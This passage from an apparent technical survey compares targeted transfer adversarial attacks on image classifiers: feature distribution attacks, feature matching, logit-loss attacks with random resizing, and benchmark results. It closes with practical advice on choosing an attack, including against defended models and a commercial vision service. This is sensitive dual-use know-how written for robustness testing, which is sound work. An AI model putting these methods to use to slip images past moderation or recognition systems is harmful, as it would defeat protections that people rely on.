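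Their list also includes the ICLR paper on FDA. But that paper tested only networks with the same training data, so it made no cross-dataset result that a leak could spoil. Gonçalves and colleagues do not cite the NeurIPS or workshop papers, whose tests need a separate check:

| Test | Did the surrogate learn from the black-box model's photographs? | Other help from the black-box side |
|---|---|---|
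| Set A to set B | no | none in the choice of layers |
| Set B to set A | no | the layer search used the same black-box model |
| ImageNet to set A or B | yes, by design | none in the choice of layers |
| Set A, B or C to ImageNet | yes, on part of them, by design | none in the choice of layers |
| No shared classes | no | label queries to choose the proxy |
| ImageNet to Places365 | no | label queries to choose the proxy |

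The tests described as sharing no training photographs do avoid the leak, apart from a minor flaw in the attack from set B to set A. Inkawhich and colleagues searched for the best layers with a surrogate trained on set A and tested them on the same DenseNet-121 that later served as the black-box model in this attack. This probably made little difference, since the attack did worse in this direction than in the other. A real attacker could also make the label queries, and the workshop paper states them plainly, so they are a drawback of the method rather than a leak.

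Gonçalves and colleagues also propose an attack without the leak. They train a generator on ImageNet alone and guide it with one picture of the target class, so the attack needs no proxy or label queries. The generator learns to match that picture's features in a middle layer of the surrogate. With ResNet-50, matching the last layer's scores instead worked less well on classes the generator had not seen. This fits the finding that the output loss hurt the attack when the labels differed.

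With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the attack reached the target on 8% to 11% of attempts against models that distinguish 200 species of bird. On the two ten-class datasets, it reached the target on 19.3% of attempts for house numbers and 11.8% for CIFAR-10. A generator that ignored the requested target and always produced the same label would score 0.5% on the birds and 10% on the ten-class datasets, so the bird result is much more impressive than the CIFAR-10 result.

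Gonçalves and colleagues write that cross-dataset attacks had previously worked only without a chosen target, which overlooks the Places365 results. The rates from the two studies are not comparable, because they averaged over every class in each dataset, while the 80.8% for shoe shops comes from the best of twenty selected pairs.

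## Whether the trained classifiers are worth their cost

A tester can run a targeted transfer attack without training classifiers, either by copying the features of a photograph of the target class or by attacking the surrogate's output with a better loss and more rounds than TMIM had in the founding papers. Neither option needs a large labelled dataset or the days of computation that training classifiers for all of ImageNet would take, so FDA has to transfer well enough to justify the extra data and computation.

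### Copying one photograph

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), introduced the Activation Attack a year before FDA. To turn a goose into a fire truck, the attacker takes a photograph $x_{tgt}$ of a fire truck and alters the goose photograph to reduce the Euclidean distance between the two feature maps at one layer:

$$J_{AA} = \| f_l(x_{tgt}) - f_l(x+\delta) \|_2$$

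For ImageNet, the attack has 20 photographs of each class to choose from and aims at the one whose features are furthest from the original image's. It takes ten momentum steps, as TMIM does, so the two differ only in their loss.

On CIFAR-10, 75.1% of the images the attack made on DenseNet-121 were classified as the target class by ResNet-50, compared with 42.5% for TMIM. Between ImageNet versions of the same networks, the rates were only 2.57% and 2.25%, with a perturbation budget of about 18 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The attack's error rate on ImageNet was 80.6%, compared with 47.8% for TMIM, so it usually caused a misclassification, but rarely as the target class.

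The angles between feature maps suggest why. The later layers of the CIFAR-10 network separated the classes well, but no layer of the ImageNet network did. Moving an image's features towards those of one particular fire truck may therefore not move them towards those of fire trucks in general. Inkawhich and colleagues suggested, as future work, aiming at the centre of a class's examples, and FDA later addressed the problem by modelling the whole class.

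### Ignoring where things are in the picture

The Activation Attack compares the two feature maps position by position. If the fire truck is on the left of its photograph, the attack tries to reproduce its features on the left of the goose photograph, although a fire truck on the right would get the same label. The two attacks in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* avoid this by comparing statistics that don't depend on position.

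A feature map has $M$ positions, with a list of channel values at each one. Write $s_1, \dots, s_M$ for these lists in the altered image and $t_1, \dots, t_M$ for those in the target photograph. The pair-wise attack minimises

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, s_j) + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(t_i, t_j) - \frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, t_j),$$

where $k$ is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two lists are. Statisticians call this quantity the squared maximum mean discrepancy. Each sum covers every pair of positions, so shuffling the positions leaves the result unchanged.

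The choice of kernel determines what the attack matches. With the linear kernel $k(s,t) = s^\top t$, the formula reduces to $\|\bar s - \bar t\|^2$, the squared distance between the average channel values of the two images. The best version uses $k(s,t) = (s^\top t)^2$, which gives

$$\Big\| \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i s_i^\top - \frac{1}{M}\sum_j t_j t_j^\top \Big\|_F^2.$$

This compares the average product of every pair of channels, and so matches which features occur together at the same place.

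The second attack, called global-wise, is cheaper because it avoids the sums over pairs. It matches each channel's mean and variance over the picture. With $\mu$ for the means and $v$ for the variances, its loss is

$$\|\mu_s - \mu_t\| + \|v_s - v_t\|.$$

Suppose one channel responds to red paint and another to ladder rungs, and a picture has only two positions. In picture A, both channels are 1 at the first position and 0 at the second. In picture B, the paint channel is 1 only at the first position and the ladder channel is 1 only at the second. Each channel has the same mean and variance in A as in B, so the linear kernel and the global-wise attack cannot distinguish the two pictures. The squared kernel can, because the average product of the two channels is 0.5 in A and 0 in B.

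These are the targeted success rates, measured on five photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| TMIM | 2.44% | 3.96% |
| Activation Attack | 1.78% | 1.96% |
| Pair-wise, Gaussian kernel | 2.42% | 1.68% |
| Global-wise | 4.22% | 3.92% |
| Pair-wise, linear kernel | 4.40% | 3.10% |
| Pair-wise, squared kernel | 6.08% | 7.36% |

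The Activation Attack did worse than TMIM here, although it did slightly better than TMIM in its own paper. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, TMIM also beat every feature-matching attack in the table.

One weakness is that even the surrogate often doesn't assign the altered image to the target class. The paper reports a success rate of 14.88% for the squared kernel from ResNet-50 when counting only the images that the surrogate does assign to that class. Dividing the overall success rate of 7.36% by 14.88% shows that these were at most half of the images, while the same calculation gives about 99% for TMIM. Adding the output loss, which helped FDA so much, would be an obvious thing to try.

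The 6.08% is hard to compare with FDA's one-layer scores on the same pair, because those scores differ by ten points between the ICLR and NeurIPS papers. The statistic-alignment test also uses a different rule for selecting photographs, under which all four of its networks must classify each one correctly.

TMIM's score roughly indicates how hard each test is. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, it is 2.4% here and 2.2% to 2.3% in the FDA papers. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it is 4.0% here and about 3% in the FDA papers. FDA is therefore probably well ahead, but measuring the gap would require running the methods with the same photographs, network weights, budget and number of rounds.

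### Using the surrogate's own classifier

Another way to avoid training is to make the perturbation consistent with itself. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* describes an attack that needs no photograph of the target class. In each round, the attacker takes a random crop $c$ of the original image, enlarges it to full size, and applies the same perturbation to both. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, the attack lowers the output loss on both images and raises the cosine similarity of their features. With a weight $\lambda$, the loss is roughly

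$$J(x+\delta, y_{tgt}) + J(c+\delta, y_{tgt}) - \lambda \cos\big(f_l(x+\delta),\, f_l(c+\delta)\big).$$

The idea is that if a perturbation produces "fire truck" when added to any part of the goose photograph, it must carry the features of a fire truck and can't depend on what lies beneath it. In the 2026 benchmark, the attack reached the target every time on the ResNet-50 surrogate but only 6.2% of the time on VGG-16. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting to the surrogate.

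For vision transformers, Self-Ensemble and Token Refinement (SETR), another attack in the benchmark, is a shortcut that comes closer to FDA. It adds a shared classifier after every transformer block, with a small module that refines the tokens first. Each block then produces its own class prediction, so the attacker can treat one transformer as an ensemble of shallower ones. FDA would need 12,000 binary classifiers to cover 12 blocks and 1,000 classes, whereas SETR uses one classifier for all of them. SETR still requires some training, but the amount doesn't grow with the number of target classes.

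The benchmark tests SETR only on untargeted attacks. Its average error rate over all 13 models was 54.6%, compared with 75.6% for the best attack built on a transformer. It did relatively well on VGG-16 (82.7%) and poorly on PiT, another transformer (41.5%). These results don't show whether the block-by-block predictions would guide a targeted attack as well as FDA's classifiers do. A tester with a transformer surrogate could find out with fairly little effort by replacing the auxiliary classifiers' probabilities in FDA(N) with SETR's predictions.

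### Three changes to the output attack

Zhao and colleagues argue that much of FDA's advantage came from comparing it with weak baselines. Earlier studies had typically stopped targeted attacks after 20 rounds or fewer, as was usual for untargeted attacks, although a real attacker has no reason to stop so early.

They did more than extend the run, however. Their attack keeps TMIM's momentum and adds two techniques from earlier work on untargeted attacks. In each round, it may randomly resize the image and pad it back to full size before computing the gradient. It then smooths the gradient by averaging neighbouring pixels, which approximates the average gradient over many slightly shifted copies of the image. The final change is to replace the cross-entropy with the loss of the Logit attack:

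$$L_{logit} = -z_t(x+\delta)$$

When Zhao and colleagues tried the techniques one at a time, only resizing gave substantial targeted transfer. Momentum alone or smoothing alone made little difference, even over 300 rounds, so TMIM would probably have remained a weak baseline however long the FDA team had run it. Resizing presumably helps because a pattern that works at only one scale and position no longer lowers the loss reliably, and such a pattern is likely to be a quirk of the surrogate.

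With all the techniques in place, the logit loss gains far more from a longer run than the cross-entropy does. The budget is 16/255, and the figures are targeted success rates in percent:

| Surrogate and black-box model | Cross-entropy, 20 rounds | Cross-entropy, 300 | Logit, 20 rounds | Logit, 100 | Logit, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 42.6 | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
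| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 13.1 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 39.7 | 43.7 |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 35.3 | 38.7 |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Inception v3 to DenseNet-121 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.3 |

A re-run confirmed the main result. The rise from 31.4% to 71.8% quoted earlier from *Logit Margin Matters* is the five-run average for the first pair in the table. The choice of surrogate matters as much as it did for FDA, since attacks from VGG-16 and Inception v3 rarely reach the target with either loss.

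Stopping early can also reverse a ranking. In a test with several surrogates, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 rounds, but cross-entropy led by 87.7% to 84.4% after 100 rounds.

The gap between the two losses also depends on the target. When the target was the label the model ranked second for the clean photograph, Zhao and colleagues found the cross-entropy slightly ahead of the logit loss, at 89.9% compared with 83.8%. For the lowest-ranked label, it was far behind, at 25.1% compared with 52.8%. The re-run gave similar figures for the logit loss but 77.4% and 7.0% for the cross-entropy, so the cross-entropy's lead on easy targets may not be real.

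### Why the cross-entropy levels off

*Logit Margin Matters* writes the cross-entropy's gradient, given earlier in another form, with a separate term for each rival class $i$ (as before, $\phi$ stands for the surrogate's last features, and $w$ and $p$ for each class's weights and probability):

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi} = -\sum_{i \neq t} p_i\,(w_t - w_i).$$

Each term pushes the features towards the target class and away from one rival, in proportion to the rival's probability. With only one rival, that probability is $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the margin between the target's logit and the rival's. It is 0.25% at a margin of 6, 0.0045% at 10, and two in a billion at 20. In attacks on ResNet-50, the target's and rivals' logits fell together once the margin had levelled off. With the logit loss, which has the constant gradient $-w_t$, the margin kept growing.

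A large margin on the surrogate is useful because the black-box model's class boundaries are in slightly different places. An image that barely counts as a fire truck on one network may fall outside the class on another.

The vanishing gradient can't fully explain the levelling off, because the momentum method normalises the gradient, which cancels the shrinkage, as it does in plain FDA.

What does change is the direction. After division by $1-p_t$, the cross-entropy pushes the features along

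$$w_t - \sum_{i \neq t} \frac{p_i}{1-p_t}\, w_i,$$

which is the target's weight vector minus a weighted average of the rivals' vectors. Suppose the two leading rivals trail the target by 8 and 11, and the others are negligible. The closer one then gets 95% of the weight. The attack spends much of its effort pushing down one class, which is probably one that looks similar to the target, and the black-box model may have a different closest rival.

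Zhao and colleagues' results with the Carlini–Wagner loss also support this. That loss rewards the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. Its gradient doesn't fade as the gap grows, unless the user sets a limit on the gap. Even so, attacks made on ResNet-50 did about 20% worse on average with it than with the logit loss. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suppressing other classes is unnecessary and may keep the target's own logit lower.

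Dividing all the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax changes both the size and the direction of the gradient. With $T = 5$, a margin of 10 counts as 2, so a single rival keeps a probability of 12%, and the two rivals in the example would split the weight 65 to 35. At very high temperatures, all the rivals count equally and their average is close to zero, so only $w_t$, the direction of the logit loss, remains. The measured results are consistent with this. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 after 300 rounds, the cross-entropy scores 42.7% at the normal temperature of 1, 77.8% at 5 and 72.3% at 100, which is close to the logit loss's 71.8%.

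No single temperature suits every surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the black-box model, a temperature of 5 reaches only 7.8%, compared with 13.9% for the logit loss.

Before comparing losses, a tester should check that the code normalises each gradient before adding it to the running total. If it doesn't, the large gradients of the first rounds will dominate the total, because later ones are thousands of times smaller, and the cross-entropy will look worse than it needs to. The same applies to FDA with the output loss, since it still uses an ordinary cross-entropy. Raising that cross-entropy's temperature is a one-line change that might improve FDA as well, though it would require a new search for the weight.

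### The one comparison with FDA

Zhao and colleagues compared their attack with FDA only in the test that starts from random noise and has no pixel budget, because the FDA team had not released its code. The FDA figures they give match those in the NeurIPS paper exactly, so they probably copied them and did not run FDA themselves. They ran their own attacks for the same 200 rounds without momentum, and apparently kept the resizing and smoothing. In the table, ResNet-50 is the surrogate, and the PGD row is the output-loss baseline from the NeurIPS paper:

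| Attack | DenseNet-121 returns the target | VGG-16 returns the target |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.1% | 6.1% |
| FDA, four layers + output loss | 65.8% | 48.1% |
| Cross-entropy, resizing and smoothing | 69.3% | 54.1% |
| Po+Trip, resizing and smoothing | 88.1% | 67.8% |
| Logit, resizing and smoothing | 84.1% | 74.2% |

PGD and the cross-entropy attack both use the same output loss for 200 rounds, without momentum or a budget, yet one reaches DenseNet-121's target seven times as often as the other. The most likely cause is the resizing and smoothing, although the step size and network weights may also differ. The four sets of auxiliary classifiers bring no advantage over the stronger of these two attacks.

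But the classifiers may still be useful, because FDA ran without resizing or smoothing. If the classifiers and the random transformations rule out perturbations that exploit mostly the same quirks of the surrogate, FDA would gain little from resizing. If they rule out different quirks, combining them could work better than using either alone. This would be easy to test, because the tester can resize the image before each pass of FDA.

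Under the usual budget of 16/255, the logit attack's published success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 is 72.5%, well above the 57.9% for FDA with five layers and the output loss. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, FDA does better, with 50.1% against the logit attack's 43.7%. Neither gap is reliable, because the two studies used different photographs, different rules for choosing target classes and very different numbers of rounds. Still, the results suggest that whether the classifiers are worth training may depend on the surrogate.

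TTP, which trains a generator for each target class, offers some evidence on whether training is worthwhile in general. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, it slightly beat the logit attack on DenseNet-121, by 79.6% to 75.9%, but with four ResNets as surrogates, the logit attack led by 99.4% to 92.9%. *Logit Margin Matters* later trained the same kind of generator with ordinary cross-entropy at a temperature of 5. These generators had an average success rate of 90% over the four black-box models, compared with 80% for TTP's more elaborate loss and 76% for cross-entropy at the normal temperature. TTP's loss therefore seems less necessary than it would look if compared only with cross-entropy at the normal temperature.

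The logit attack has also had some success against a commercial system. Zhao and colleagues made 100 images on four surrogates at once and sent them to Google Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service. The target appeared among the first ten labels for 18 images with the logit loss, compared with 7 with the cross-entropy. The re-run got 16 with the logit loss. Counting any of the first ten labels as a hit is generous, and they treated labels with similar meanings as the same class, but the attacker did not need to query the service while making the images.

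### What the 2026 benchmark adds

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests many more attacks under the same conditions. It uses 1,000 photographs with assigned target labels, steps of 1.6/255 and, for most attacks, a ResNet-50 surrogate. The black-box models are three other convolutional networks, four transformer-type networks and five defences. The defences are an adversarially trained network, the denoiser from the 2017 contest, randomised smoothing, and two purifiers (NRP and DiffPure) that try to remove the perturbation before classification.

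The paper cites the ICLR and NeurIPS versions of FDA, along with the Activation Attack and statistic alignment, but reports no results for any of them. None of the targeted attacks it does test trains a classifier for each layer.

The benchmark's own results also give little support to its conclusion that intermediate representations consistently beat output scores. The published averages include the surrogate, which inflates the scores of attacks that fit it closely. Leaving it out gives these targeted success rates:

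| Attack | Works on | ResNet-50 surrogate | Average over the 12 other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean feature mixup | features at many layers | 99.1% | 32.4% |
| Logit | output | 57.2% | 11.2% |
| Logit margin | output | 56.5% | 11.0% |
| Feature space fine-tuning | a middle layer | 97.3% | 6.3% |
| Po+Trip | output | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| BFA | a middle layer | 24.8% | 2.5% |
| ILPD | a middle layer | 14.2% | 0.6% |

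BFA and ILPD were designed for untargeted attacks, so their low scores are expected. Wang and colleagues cite clean feature mixup, feature space fine-tuning and Po+Trip in support of intermediate layers. But Po+Trip computes its loss from the surrogate's logits, and feature space fine-tuning does worse than the logit attack, so only clean feature mixup supports their case.

Even clean feature mixup is an awkward example. It blends features after certain convolutional layers and every fully connected layer, so the attack evidently still runs to the end of the network. It doesn't try to match the target class's features at any layer. Its effect may be closer to that of random resizing, since both disturb the computation so that the perturbation can't rely on exact details of the surrogate.

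Results from another part of the benchmark fit this reading. L2T, which learns which combination of image transformations to apply in each round, averages 53.0% over the same 12 models, more than any attack in the table. Everywhere Attack, which attacks many small regions of the image at once, averages 36.4%. The earlier caution about comparing categories applies here, and many of the best transformation attacks process several copies of the image in each round. Still, changing the image during the attack seems to improve transfer more than moving the objective to a middle layer does.

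The table may also understate the logit attack. The attack makes VGG-16 predict the target class in 22.8% of cases here, compared with 62.7% in the original study. It fails on the surrogate in more than 40% of cases, whereas Zhao and colleagues reported perfect success on theirs. The benchmark recommends newer ResNet weights, trained with stronger data augmentation, and shrinks the images to 224 × 224. Its default for this category is momentum alone, and the paper leaves each attack's exact settings to the accompanying code. If the logit attack ran without random resizing, its results in the table are lower than it can achieve.

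Training for a target is still competitive on this benchmark. M3D, which trains a generator against two networks at once and penalises perturbations on which their outputs differ, averages 43.3% over the 12 models. TTP averages 26.5%, more than twice the logit attack's score.

### Choosing between them

The sensible starting point for most testers is the long attack on the output, with random resizing and either the logit loss or a raised temperature. It needs only the photographs to be attacked, and it can target any label the surrogate has. Zhao and colleagues report about one second per image for 100 rounds on a graphics processor from 2016, so 300 rounds on 1,000 images would take under an hour. If a report compares FDA only with ten-round TMIM, a reviewer should ask for a comparison with this attack as well.

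Classifiers make more sense when the tester has few target classes and many images. Training the five classifiers for one class takes 512,000 forward passes through the surrogate. An attack of 300 rounds needs 290 more rounds per image than FDA's ten. Each round takes about as long as three forward passes, since the backward pass takes roughly twice as long as the forward one, so the longer attack adds the equivalent of about 870 forward passes per image. The classifiers therefore break even at about 590 images per target class, before counting the work of training the classifiers themselves. A company checking whether any of 50,000 uploads could pass as "harmless" is far beyond that point. But the saving disappears if FDA also needs hundreds of rounds to perform as well.

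The case for FDA is also stronger when the surrogate and the black-box model have different labels. In the test between a model with 1,000 narrow classes and one with 15 broad ones, attacking five layers worked far better than TMIM, and adding the output loss made the results worse. It is unknown whether the logit loss with resizing would suffer in the same way, but the Google Cloud Vision result suggests that it can transfer between label sets at least some of the time. A tester in this position who already has the labelled photographs should run both attacks.

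Matching the features of a single photograph is reasonable when the tester has one or two pictures of the target and no dataset to train on. The squared kernel is the better choice, preferably with the output loss added if the surrogate has the target's label. The attack's published success rates are so low that a failure would be almost no evidence that the black-box model is robust. It is therefore more useful as a quick first attempt than as a basis for decisions.

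None of these methods has been shown to work on a well-defended model. Benchmark scores were near zero against the four defences other than the 2017 denoiser. The main exception was OPS, which combines random image transformations with random perturbations and reached the target in 36% to 49% of cases against those four. It also did better against them than against most of the undefended networks, the reverse of the usual pattern, so a tester should reproduce the result before relying on it. If the result holds, a tester with a defended model should start with OPS and leave the auxiliary classifiers for later.
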